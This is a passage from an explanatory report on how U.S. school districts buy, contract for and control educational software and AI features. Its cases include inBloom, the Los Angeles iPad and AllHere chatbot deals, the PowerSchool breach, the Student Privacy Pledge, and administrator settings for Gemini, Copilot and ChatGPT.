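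Public buyers had power over inBloom because it couldn't survive without them. But they used that power by leaving under political pressure, and nobody had to prove that inBloom had broken a contract term. The buyers also didn't get a better version of the product. The long-term effects came through legislation. Data & Society found that state lawmakers introduced more than 400 bills on student data afterward. The software industry also wrote its own privacy pledge. Schools still needed to store records, and they increasingly bought closed commercial systems to do it. A decade later, thieves stole the records of nearly 50 million people from one of those systems.

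### The Los Angeles iPads

In 2013 the Los Angeles Unified School District announced that it would give an iPad to each of its 650,000 students, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). The school board approved a first purchase of about $30 million from Apple that June. The price of each device included a digital curriculum that its publisher, Pearson, had not finished writing. Within weeks of the first deliveries, students had worked out how to remove the settings that blocked social media.

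Superintendent John Deasy halted the contract in August 2014, after the release of emails showing that he and his staff had been in touch with Apple and Pearson before bidding began. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contract and closed the case without charges. In 2015 the district refused to pay for more of the Pearson software, complaining that most students couldn't use it, and received a settlement of about $6.4 million.

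The settlement was a success for the contract, because the district complained that it hadn't received what it bought and got money back. It helped that Apple and Pearson were large companies that could afford to pay. Still, $6.4 million was small next to what the district had spent, and the rules on competitive bidding had done little to prevent the mistake. Those rules are meant to ensure a fair price and an honest award, so a district can follow all of them and still buy a curriculum that doesn't exist yet.

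### The industry's privacy pledge

After inBloom, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Software and Information Industry Association launched the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014, a public list of about a dozen commitments on how companies would collect, use and share student data. Signing was voluntary, but a company that signed and then broke its commitments could be guilty of deceptive business practices, which the FTC and state attorneys general can punish. Nearly 500 companies had signed by the time the pledge ended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025).

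The pledge's list of signatories gave a district with one technician a quick way to check a vendor, but critics thought it was too quick. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ferrari (2021) argued in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that the pledge gave schools and parents "false assurance" because it had so many loopholes. Districts were also not parties to the pledge, so they couldn't enforce it themselves.

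The Future of Privacy Forum removed a company from the Student Privacy Pledge for the first time in August 2022, as THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reported. The company, Illuminate Education, stored student records for many districts and had suffered a breach between December 28, 2021 and January 8, 2022. When the forum asked whether it had encrypted all its student data, Illuminate would not say that it had. The forum then referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York, according to its *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*.

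Illuminate had been able to display the pledge until thieves broke into its systems. The forum removed PowerSchool, a much larger records company, in 2025, after a review that also followed a breach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, PowerSchool appeared not to have used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on the account the thieves used, and didn't answer the forum's questions within 30 days. A program that checks encryption and passwords only after a theft can damage a company's reputation, but it can't do much for the students.

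The forum retired the pledge on April 25, 2025. By then, more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws that applied to vendors whether or not they had signed the pledge, and many of those laws went further. John Verdi of the forum also said that the pledge had not been designed for the problems AI raises (Mollenkamp, 2025, *Edtech’s ‘Privacy Pledge’ Is Going Away*). The companies remain bound by their promises for any data they collected as signatories.

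### AllHere and the Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles made another ambitious purchase in 2023, when it hired AllHere, a small Boston company, to build a chatbot named Ed that would answer questions from students and parents about grades, attendance and assignments. Until then, AllHere's main product had been a text-messaging service meant to reduce absences. The district said it had held a competition and received several proposals. The contract was supposed to run for five years and was worth up to $6.2 million, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026).

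The contract's terms look sensible. Keierleber (2024) reported in *Whistleblower* that the district kept the rights to the chatbot and that AllHere had to follow the district's information security policies. The company couldn't store student data outside the United States without written consent. It also had to train the chatbot to recognize confidential information and discourage users from typing it in.

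Chris Whiteley, a senior director of software engineering whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, said the company routinely broke these rules. He said the software attached students' personal information to every prompt, even when the question had nothing to do with it. When a student typed "Hello," the response included her grades and her progress toward graduation. Whiteley also said that other companies received and logged this information, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad. He reported this to the district, its inspector general and state education officials, and says none of them replied. The state education department told Keierleber that it doesn't directly oversee AI programs in schools.

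A district official agreed that the conduct Whiteley described would violate the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). But the district has never publicly established whether that conduct occurred. In July 2024, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts, which he expected to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore found no published results 19 months later. The contract gave the district grounds to act on Whiteley's warning, but as far as outsiders can tell, the district didn't use them.

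AllHere's lack of money ended the project. On June 14, 2024, the company furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched off the chatbot the same day, less than three months after launching it. An official said the district hadn't suspected trouble before then. *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (Russ, 2024) reported that AllHere filed for liquidation on August 13. At a bankruptcy hearing that September, its remaining executive listed the company's savings as $18,000. Its only physical asset was a $500 laptop.

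The district had paid about $3 million by then. AllHere's bankruptcy papers listed another $2.88 million that the district owed under the contract, but the executive conceded that the company couldn't collect it because it had not "held up our part of the bargain" (Keierleber, 2024, *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*). The contract therefore protected nearly half the money, because the district hadn't paid it in advance. The district has said that it received the services it paid for, but Keierleber and Moore found this hard to substantiate, since few students or teachers seem to have used the chatbot.

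Federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud and identity theft on November 19, 2024. She has pleaded not guilty. The alleged victims are investors, who put in nearly $10 million, so the case doesn't depend on how AllHere treated students' data. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and falsely claimed New York City's schools as a customer. It isn't clear what she told Los Angeles. But a buyer who asked for audited accounts and called the listed customers would have had a good chance of catching claims like these, and neither step requires knowledge of AI.

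On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office under a warrant connected with AllHere (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026, *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office*). He resigned that June after four months on paid leave (Associated Press, 2026, *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*). He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he left.

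Miami-Dade, which Carvalho had run before moving to Los Angeles, had paid AllHere about $1.6 million for the text-messaging service, according to the Miami Herald. After the company abandoned that contract, the district moved in November 2024 to bar it from doing business there for three years, a sanction Los Angeles apparently did not use. Exclusion can be a serious threat to a vendor that wants to keep selling to schools, but AllHere was already in liquidation.

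In the summer of 2023, San Diego's school district bought a tool that suggests grades for students' writing. A year later, board members said they hadn't known about it, in which case they could hardly have set conditions on it. The tool was part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin, which the board had approved without discussion along with more than 70 other items, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024). A teacher who liked the tool said it sometimes gave students the wrong grade.

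### PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells student information systems, the databases in which districts keep names, grades, attendance and often medical details. On December 19, 2024, hackers got into its system with the stolen login of a contractor's employee. The breach, which PowerSchool disclosed in January 2025, affected nearly 50 million students and teachers and 4,700 school districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026).

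The districts that are suing say their contracts covered this risk. According to KTMC's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page from a law firm that represents them, PowerSchool had committed to protecting the data with industry-standard measures, including multi-factor authentication, regular password changes for its contractors and encryption. The districts allege that it failed to do so. According to Labaton's *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, from another firm on the plaintiffs' side, the company learned of the theft only when the thieves demanded a ransom. PowerSchool paid, but the thieves kept the data and went on to extort individual districts.

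Memphis-Shelby County Schools, which had paid PowerSchool $21 million over 12 years, sued for breach of contract, negligence and false advertising, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Other districts sued as a class. Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California refused in March 2026 to dismiss all of the claims against PowerSchool and let the districts' contract claims go ahead. The two sides are now exchanging evidence.

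Written security terms therefore gave the districts a claim they would not have had under a voluntary pledge, and that claim has survived its first serious test in court. If they win, the contract will have produced compensation several years after the theft, but it won't get the records back.

In Canada, regulators examined the buyers as well as the vendor. Twenty Ontario school boards and the province's education ministry reported the PowerSchool breach to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who investigated alongside her counterpart in Alberta. Both found that some or all of the public bodies had left necessary privacy and security terms out of their agreements, according to *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. Better drafting alone would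 not have been enough. Where the terms were adequate, Ontario's institutions had failed to enforce them, including those on multi-factor authentication, according to *IPC Rules*, by the law firm Lerners.

### What a district can enforce

If a district suspects a vendor of breaking their contract, its main remedies are to audit the vendor, demand deletion of the data, terminate the contract or seek damages, provided it wrote these remedies into the contract.

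Audit is probably the most valuable of them, because the others depend on knowing that something is wrong. An auditor could have found out in an afternoon whether PowerSchool required a second proof of identity from its contractors. An auditor who read a day's worth of Ed's prompts would have seen whether students' grades were going out with every greeting. But a district that never uses its audit clause learns little beyond what the vendor chooses to say. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner examined the York Region school board's use of Edsby, an attendance service, and found that the contract contained reasonable protections but that the board had done too little to check that the vendor was meeting its security duties, according to *IPC concludes investigation into school board’s use of cloud-based data service*.

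Old records have no educational use but can still be exposed in a breach, and deleting them does little good unless it happens before the breach. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* recommended that vendors confirm deletion whenever a board asks. It also recommended a term that keeps a vendor's duties in force if the company changes its name, structure or owner. That term would matter a great deal for small AI companies, which may well be sold during a contract.

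Terminating a contract works best when the district can do without the product. Los Angeles could switch off Ed in a day because hardly anyone used it and the information it drew on was still available through an ordinary website. A district that wanted to leave PowerSchool would have to move every student's records and retrain the staff who take attendance and enter grades. Vendors know this, so a threat to terminate is weakest against the companies that hold the most data. AI features inside a widely used office suite may become just as hard to drop.

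A damages clause is worth only what the vendor can pay. Apple and Pearson could afford to settle, and PowerSchool is large enough to be worth suing, but AllHere had only $18,000. Many companies that sell AI to schools are young and spend investors' money, so a district shouldn't rely much on a generous damages clause from one of them. It would do better to pay in installments as the vendor delivers working software, and to require insurance. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the contract terms the American Federation of Teachers proposed in September 2026 include both termination and damages. Microsoft, which can certainly afford to pay damages, accepted those terms.

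A contract doesn't always keep the district out of court, either. A Chicago student sued over Naviance, a college-planning platform that PowerSchool had acquired, alleging that outside companies had intercepted students' communications without consent. The defendants agreed to pay $17.25 million, and the Chicago Board of Education joined the technology companies in the settlement, according to K-12 Dive.

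### What regulators can enforce

Unlike districts, government agencies can demand documents from a company they have no contract with. Their orders can also protect students in every district at once, but agencies tend to act late.

In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department sued Edmodo, a platform on which teachers set assignments and messaged their classes. The government alleged that Edmodo had collected personal information from children under 13 without proper consent and used it for advertising. Edmodo had relied on schools and teachers to get parents' consent, but had explained this badly, in terms of service that few would have read. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay it. The company had closed its American service the previous year.

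The Edmodo order required the company to destroy any models or algorithms it had built with children's information collected without consent from parents or schools. Few district contracts include this requirement, and ordinary deletion clauses don't cover models. A district could ask an AI vendor to accept the same duty in advance, though a vendor that rents its model from a larger company couldn't easily comply.

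Illuminate's case took almost four years. California, New York and Connecticut announced a $5.1 million settlement with the company in November 2025. The FTC followed in December with a proposed order that required better security and the deletion of unneeded data, but imposed no fine. According to the FTC, the breach had exposed the records of about 10 million students, and the hacker had used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The regulators deserve most of the credit for these results. The pledge helped a little, since the Future of Privacy Forum based its referral on it, but New York's encryption requirement was already law.

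### Do school apps keep their promises?

Breaches and lawsuits show what happened at the companies that got caught. Learning how common broken promises are requires testing many products, including those nobody has complained about.

In 2022, Internet Safety Labs, an American nonprofit, published a study of apps that a sample of 663 US schools recommended or required. It found that 96% of the apps shared data with third parties. Some of that sharing may be permitted, because a company that hosts an app's database counts as a third party, and privacy agreements normally allow it to receive data. In the same year, Human Rights Watch published a study of more than 160 online learning products that 49 governments had endorsed during the pandemic. It concluded that, by its own reading of children's rights, 89% of the products handled data in ways that put those rights at risk or violated them.

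Both studies suggest that official approval is a poor guide to what an app does with data. But neither compared an app's behavior with the agreement a particular district had signed, so they don't show what share of vendors break their contracts. That share could be much lower than 89%, or a district's agreement might make no difference to what an app does.

A district could commission similar tests of the products it uses, since researchers don't need the vendor's help to record the data that leaves a student's device. For an AI product, these tests would miss any data that the vendor's servers then pass to another company. Whiteley alleged that this happened with Ed, with AllHere's servers passing students' details to an AI service run by another company.

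## How administrator controls decide which AI features a student sees

A district that doubts a vendor's promises can sometimes switch the product off. Google, Microsoft and Apple give school administrators settings for students' accounts and devices. A change usually takes effect within a day and needs no new contract. When a vendor adds AI to a product the district already uses, choosing these settings may be the only decision anyone in the district makes about it.

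Administrators can change these controls quickly, but with less openness. In September 2026, the Los Angeles school district announced that software was blocking all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets. The news surprised both parents and the school board, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

### The layers of control

A student sees an AI feature only if every relevant setting allows it. From the account outward, the layers are:

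1. The age label, which marks an account as a child's or an adult's.
2. The organizational unit, a group of accounts that share the same settings, such as one grade or one school.
3. The service switch, which turns a whole product on or off.
4. The feature switch, which turns AI on or off inside a product.
5. Browser and device policies, which the district sets through device management software.
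6. The network filter, which blocks websites on the school's internet connection.

Google labels each account as either under 18 or 18 or older. School accounts count as under 18 unless an administrator marks them otherwise, according to Google's documentation on access by age. The under-18 label blocks some services completely, including any that lack their own on/off switch, and keeps students out of Search Labs, where Google offers experimental search features. But in some countries, students with this label can still get AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results.

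Mistakes in age labels can harm both students and teachers. A 17-year-old whose account is in the teachers' unit gets the adult version of Google's services. If an administrator accidentally labels a teacher as under 18, the teacher loses access to some services, and after 30 days Google starts deleting the data she created in them.

An organizational unit inherits its settings from the unit above it unless an administrator overrides them. A district can therefore switch a service off for everyone and back on for its high schools. Administrators can also create groups that cut across units, such as one for a club with members from several grades. If a group and a unit have different settings, the group's setting applies. A district that has all its students in one unit must sort the accounts into separate units, or create groups, before it can give third graders and eleventh graders different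 settings.

The service switch for Google's Gemini chatbot has affected children since June 2025, when Google opened the app to school users of all ages (Google, 2025). Some AI features have no switch of their own, such as AI Mode, a part of Google Search that works like a chatbot. According to PBS News, Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews children's media and technology, warned in July 2026 that students could therefore use AI Mode on any device that can access Google, including school Chromebooks.

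Feature switches can leave gaps too. Google has separate switches for Gemini in Gmail, in Meet, in Chat, and in Drive and its document apps. According to Google's instructions, a person in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a Drive file after an administrator has turned Gemini off for Drive. Google limits the paid add-on with the fullest set of these features to users aged 18 or older, so this gap probably affects teachers more than students, although teachers' Drive folders contain a lot of students' work.

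Students can also reach AI features through the browser. In 2025, a high school English teacher in Los Angeles noticed that students who had struggled all semester were suddenly getting A's on tests. A student eventually showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had made easier to open from Chrome's search bar, The Markup (2025) reported. Switching off the Gemini app would presumably not have blocked Lens. The Gemini assistant in Chrome also has its own browser policy, which Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists under "Gemini integrations."

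Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that some browser policies follow a student's account, while others apply to a particular computer even if nobody signs in. On a shared library computer, a student can avoid the settings on her school account by not signing in. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search tools with signed-in children's accounts. Its head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, noted that students who aren't logged in might get less appropriate results, Herold reported.

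A network filter works without the vendor's cooperation and can block products the district has no contract with, as Chicago's does. It is much less useful against AI inside a website that students need for other reasons. Districts have partly addressed this problem on their own devices. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, said many districts had removed students' ability to converse with Google's AI summary, according to K-12 Dive. Los Angeles has disabled the summaries entirely.

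### Gemini in Google Classroom

In August 2026, Google opened a Gemini tab to students of all ages in Google Classroom, the platform where teachers post assignments and students hand in their work. Students can use Gemini to make flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with math and writing assignments, and generate images (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*).

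The tab has its own feature switch, but it also depends on two service switches. By Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, as it stood that August, a student sees the tab only if all of these are true:

- The account has the role of student in Classroom.
- Gemini in Classroom is on.
- The Gemini app or Gemini Notebook is on. (Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, is a study tool that works from documents the user supplies.)

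Three invented districts show how this works. Every student account in them has the student role and the under-18 label.

Ashby is a small district whose only technician has never changed Google's AI settings. Gemini in Classroom, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook are all on, so every student from kindergarten up sees the Gemini tab.

Brookfield's board has told parents that students won't have a chatbot. Its technician turned off the Gemini app for all students but left Gemini Notebook on because it sounded like a place to take notes. Gemini in Classroom is also still on. Students see the tab because access to Gemini Notebook is enough to meet the last condition.

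Carver wants Gemini in high school only. For its middle school unit, it turned off Gemini in Classroom and Gemini Notebook but forgot to turn off the Gemini app. A seventh grader sees no Gemini tab in Classroom, but she can still chat with Gemini by signing in to its website with her school account. Carver also has a group for its robotics club, with Gemini in Classroom turned on. The two seventh graders in the club see the tab because the group's setting overrides their unit's.

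| Student | Gemini in Classroom | Gemini app | Gemini Notebook | Sees the tab? | Can open Gemini elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any student in Ashby | On | On | On | Yes | Yes |
| Any student in Brookfield | On | Off | On | Yes | Only Gemini Notebook |
| Seventh grader in Carver | Off | On | Off | No | Yes, the app |
| Seventh grader in Carver's robotics club | On, through the group | On | Off | Yes | Yes, the app |

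Brookfield could hide the tab by turning off either Gemini in Classroom or Gemini Notebook. To keep its promise to parents, it would have to turn off Gemini Notebook, because students can also open Notebook on its own website. Carver needs to turn off the Gemini app for its middle school and check which students are in each group.

Tammy Wincup, who runs the school safety company Securly, told Jiang that administrators have to play "whack-a-mole" to work out where students can use Gemini. A statement that a school has turned Gemini off can be ambiguous. The principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio told Jiang that it was off there because teachers hadn't had training, but the article's photo captions describe a social studies class at the school using the Gemini app on August 28. Perhaps the school had turned off only part of Gemini, or had changed the setting after that lesson.

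The simplest way to check which AI features a student sees is to sign in as a student. Microsoft advises administrators to test changes to age labels with a representative student account. A district could test Google's settings the same way, with one account for each unit and each group.

### Defaults and age limits at other companies

Google is unusual in offering a general chatbot to young children through their school accounts. In December 2026, the main products compared as follows.

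| Product | Youngest student who can use it on a school account | What happens if the administrator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | No minimum age | Students can use it |
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | 13 | Students can't use it |
| ChatGPT | None; district accounts are for staff | Students can't use it |
| Claude | None; the classroom product is for teachers | Students can't use it |

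Google plans to change its default so that, from 2027, its main AI tools are off for school students unless an administrator turns them on, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*.

Microsoft has three age labels. *Step 9* of its setup instructions explains that "Minor" is generally for students under 13, "NotAdult" for those aged 13 to 17, and "Adult" for those 18 and over. If a district has registered with Microsoft as a K-12 organization, its students can't use Copilot Chat until someone fills in their age labels, and those labeled "Minor" can't use it at all. Microsoft opened Copilot Chat to teenagers in August 2025, according to the company blog post *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+* (jseghersMSFT, 2025).

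An age limit of 13 divides many seventh-grade classes, which contain both 12- and 13-year-olds. If a teacher builds a lesson around Copilot, some students may be unable to open the tool. The district also has to remember to update students' age labels as they have birthdays, though Microsoft lets administrators do this fairly quickly by uploading a spreadsheet.

Since September, Microsoft has also added a stronger control that keeps students in its Study and Learn agent, a version of Copilot that is supposed to help them work through a problem instead of giving them the answer. The agent already opened first in K-12 accounts, but students could switch to ordinary Copilot unless the district stopped them. In September, a district that wanted to allow only Study and Learn had to block every other agent individually, and Microsoft warned in its instructions that new agents "aren't blocked automatically."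 Microsoft announced the single control on November 2 in *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode*. By December 7 administrators could use it, and it also covered Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Edge browser, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026).

OpenAI's school product, ChatGPT for Teachers, is for educators and staff, so a district can have an agreement with OpenAI that gives it no control over how its students use ChatGPT. The product expanded to 55 more school systems in 20 states in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts*. Teenagers can use a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, through personal accounts. An October update added a college planner, flashcards and quizzes to it, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*,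 but the update doesn't give districts control over those accounts. Anthropic was the strictest of these companies when Jiang compared them in September, because it barred minors from using Claude.

Apple's controls work mainly through the device. Administrators can separately restrict individual features of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into recent Apple products, such as suggested email replies, webpage summaries in the Safari browser and transcription in Notes. According to Trio, which sells device management software, these restrictions work on iPads only if the device is "supervised," meaning that an organization has enrolled it for close management. Trio found no control for Clean Up, a photo-editing feature. Visual Intelligence, which lets users ask about what the camera shows, has its own restriction only in version 27 of Apple's operating systems. A district with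 older iPads may therefore have fewer controls than a district with new iPads.

### How defaults affect what stays on

If an administrator does nothing, the vendor's default settings decide which AI features students see. Small districts are probably the most exposed to this, because their few technology staff have to follow changes at every vendor.

An administrator commenting on Microsoft's August 2025 announcement said his school system had registered as a K-12 organization but didn't use the age field, and asked whether students would remain blocked from Copilot. Under Microsoft's current instructions they would, because the field is blank. He seems to have wanted the block, but a district that had never thought about Copilot would have had the same result.

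With Gemini, by contrast, children gained access if administrators did nothing. In March 2026, Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* still listed the feature as limited to users aged 18 or older, so administrators who didn't want children to use it had no reason to turn it off. When Google opened it to all ages that August, it was on by default and stayed off only where an administrator had already turned it off for students.

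Google's defaults for AI features in Chrome changed in the same direction. In June 2024, Google listed the default for school customers as off. By May 2026, Google allowed the features by default, though without using schools' data to improve its models. A district that never set a policy would have gained AI features in the browser without choosing to.

Google gives notice of some changes. Before it made Gemini and NotebookLM available to all its school users, it gave administrators a period to opt out, according to *Google Workspace for K-12*, a page from LHRIC, a technology service for schools in New York's lower Hudson Valley. Google also announced the August change to Classroom in June, and it says administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. But notice only helps if it reaches the right person, and Plymouth's principal learned about the August change from a news story. Torney told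 Jiang that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission."

These cases show what happens when administrators leave a default in place, but not how often they do so. Google and Microsoft could presumably count the districts that have changed each default, and publishing those counts would show how much defaults matter. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a district with Gemini switched on wants it or hasn't checked the setting.

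An off-by-default setting can also keep a useful AI tool out of a classroom, because the teacher has to wait for an administrator to enable it, and an overworked administrator may never do so. Still, that seems the better error to make with young children, since a district can turn on a chatbot later but can't undo the conversations children have already had with one it didn't know was on.

### Who can read the conversations

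Once a feature is on, a district that keeps the chats can check how students use it. Administrators can search conversations in the Gemini app through Vault, Google's archive for an organization's records, and export what they find. They can also see how much people use Gemini and decide how long it saves chats, according to Google's *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026). Teachers can directly read students' chats when they assign work in Classroom with Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks students questions instead of giving them answers, according to Constantin's *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (2026).

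Logs matter because adults often don't know what students are asking. Arman Jaffer, who runs Brisk, told Jiang that the difficulty is the gap between how teachers think students use Gemini and how they actually do. He has a commercial interest in saying this, since Brisk sells tools that work alongside Google's, but a teacher with thirty students can't watch every screen.

A searchable archive helps mainly after someone has raised a concern. If a parent reports that a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice about dieting, an administrator can look up the conversation and show it to the vendor. Without a complaint, someone with the time and training to interpret the results would have to search the archive regularly to find such a conversation, and many districts have no such person.

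If a district deletes chats after a few days, a conversation may be gone before a parent complains about it. But keeping chats for years creates an archive of children's private worries that hackers could steal and staff could read without a good reason. Parents may also have a right under FERPA to inspect stored chats. A district could reasonably keep them for a semester, restrict who may search them and tell students that the chats aren't private.

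In November 2026, Google began rolling out a Search history setting that can save AI responses along with a student's searches and uploaded images. The student can delete this history or stop saving it, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. An administrator can stop Google from saving it only by turning off the Search service. Letting students delete their history is good for their privacy but makes it hard for a school to investigate a harmful AI response.

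### What the switches can't do

A district can turn Gemini on or off for a student, but it can't use that switch to allow questions about quadratic equations and block questions about dieting. Once Gemini is on, Google decides which subjects it will discuss. Google applies stricter content policies to users under 18, and the Classroom tab suggests prompts based on the student's assignment, but the student can still type a different one. Microsoft's new lock can keep a student in a tutoring mode, which changes how Copilot helps with homework, but it doesn't let a district limit Copilot to approved topics.

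Google's age label also gives a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old the same protections, because both are under 18. A district can use organizational units to give Gemini to one and not the other, but it can't choose a gentler version for first graders. Jiang reported that in January 2026 Common Sense Media criticized Gemini's responses to children's prompts, partly because they differed little between a kindergartner and a high school senior. A district that wants something suitable for six-year-olds would have to find a different product or keep AI off in the early grades. Microsoft's labels are better in this respect because they separate children under 13 from teenagers, but 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds still share a label.

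The district's account settings also don't apply when a student uses a personal account or her own phone. On iPads the district owns, it can require students to sign in with school Apple accounts instead of their own. Those controls don't work on devices that students bring from home, according to Microsoft's guide to managing Apple devices. On her own phone, a student can use ChatGPT for Teens, where OpenAI's rules apply instead of the district's. OpenAI puts users into this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents get additional controls, but the school has none and can't search the chats.

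ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reported that teenagers were already using ChatGPT for schoolwork, questions about daily life and companionship when OpenAI launched the teen version. In Plymouth, the principal said that nearly all his students could already reach Gemini on their smartphones. He told Jiang that the issue was who is learning to use AI, rather than who has it.

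His remark is the core of an argument for leaving AI on. If a high school switches off Gemini, its students may just use a chatbot on their phones, where no teacher can see the conversation and no contract protects the data. This argument is fairly strong for older students, though it works better for a supervised tool like Guided Learning than for an open chatbot. It is much weaker for a six-year-old, who is less likely to have a phone and may first use a chatbot on a school device. A district's controls therefore probably matter most in elementary school, even though most of the public argument about cheating concerns teenagers.

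## What happens when a vendor changes a product already in use

Unlike a textbook, most school software can change after a district buys it. It runs on the vendor's servers, so every customer gets the current version and nobody can keep the old one. A reviewer can only approve what the product does at the time of the review, and students may be using something quite different months later.

Standard terms for online software usually let the vendor add, change and remove features while the agreement runs. Vendors need some of this freedom to fix security holes quickly, without waiting for a school board to approve each repair. But the same terms let a vendor add a chatbot. If the chatbot comes as a free update, the district buys nothing, so its purchasing rules don't apply.

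Vendors can also bring a new product under an old agreement. Google divides its school products into core services, which its main education agreement covers, and additional services, which have separate terms. In 2025 it made the Gemini app and NotebookLM core services in every school edition, according to LHRIC. This probably improved privacy, since it gave students' chats the same contractual protection as their documents. But it also meant that every district using the suite now had an agreement covering a chatbot, including districts that had not requested one.

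A customer who dislikes a change can normally withhold payment, as Los Angeles did over Pearson's unfinished curriculum. Google's basic education suite is free, so a district has no payment to withhold. Districts do pay for the laptops that run it, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, puts American schools' spending on student laptops at more than $30 billion as of 2024. But much of that money goes to laptop manufacturers, and Google would lose little if one district bought fewer.

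Google also has a longer-term interest in schools. Rogelberg cites an internal presentation from November 2020 on the value of getting students used to Google's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google responded that the documents "mischaracterized our work." If the presentation is a fair guide, Google wants a district's students more than anything else the district can offer, and the district can withhold them only by moving to another company's products.

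### Google opens Gemini in Classroom to all ages

In August 2026, Google turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom, previously limited to adults, for students of all ages. The change applied only in districts that already let students use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, and the tab stayed off where administrators had already disabled it.

Google could therefore argue, with only partial justification, that the change built on a choice each district had already made. A district that allowed Gemini Notebook so that juniors could study from their own notes had not decided to put a chatbot beside every assignment. Other districts may have left the earlier settings as they were without making a choice.

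Jiang reported that Google defended the new tab by arguing that students would be working from their own course materials, in a tool based on effective teaching practices and online safety measures. Google says its June notice gave schools time to prepare. That notice seems to have been a June 25 blog post, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026). By that date many American schools had closed for the summer, and teachers came back just as the feature arrived.

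Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that staff normally have time to weigh a new feature's benefits and drawbacks before adopting it. This time, districts had to decide almost immediately whether to ban Gemini. He thought this sent the message that schools must manage technological change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it." Common Sense Media objected that Google had not asked schools first and said several administrators found out only afterward.

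The timing was particularly awkward in Ohio, where the state began requiring every district that summer to have a policy on when teachers and students may use AI. A board that wrote its policy in the spring, when Gemini in Classroom was still only for adults, could have found it out of date by the first week of school.

Districts also had trouble predicting Google's defaults. In April 2025 the Gemini app was off by default for new school customers, according to Google (2025). Common Sense Media says the company announced later that year that Gemini would be on by default for the new school year, but didn't follow through at the time. Administrators who saw this might reasonably have paid less attention to the next such announcement.

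### Google makes Search conditional on AI

The criticism reached Congress that fall. On October 28, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Google on the risks of AI in schools and asked it to explain its research (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

Six days later, Google reversed its default. Chris Phillips, who runs its education business, announced in the blog post *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all be off for school students until an administrator turned them on. He wrote that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms" and that Google was acting after listening to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the post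 at length. Google promised more details before the change takes effect in early 2027.

Critics of the August change had wanted this for the three Gemini products, but the treatment of Search was a surprise. The post doesn't explicitly state that schools must accept AI to keep Search, but Phillips told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." He said that if a school bans AI, its students will lose Search and see a message that it isn't available. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reprinted his remarks.

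| | Fall 2026 | From early 2027 |
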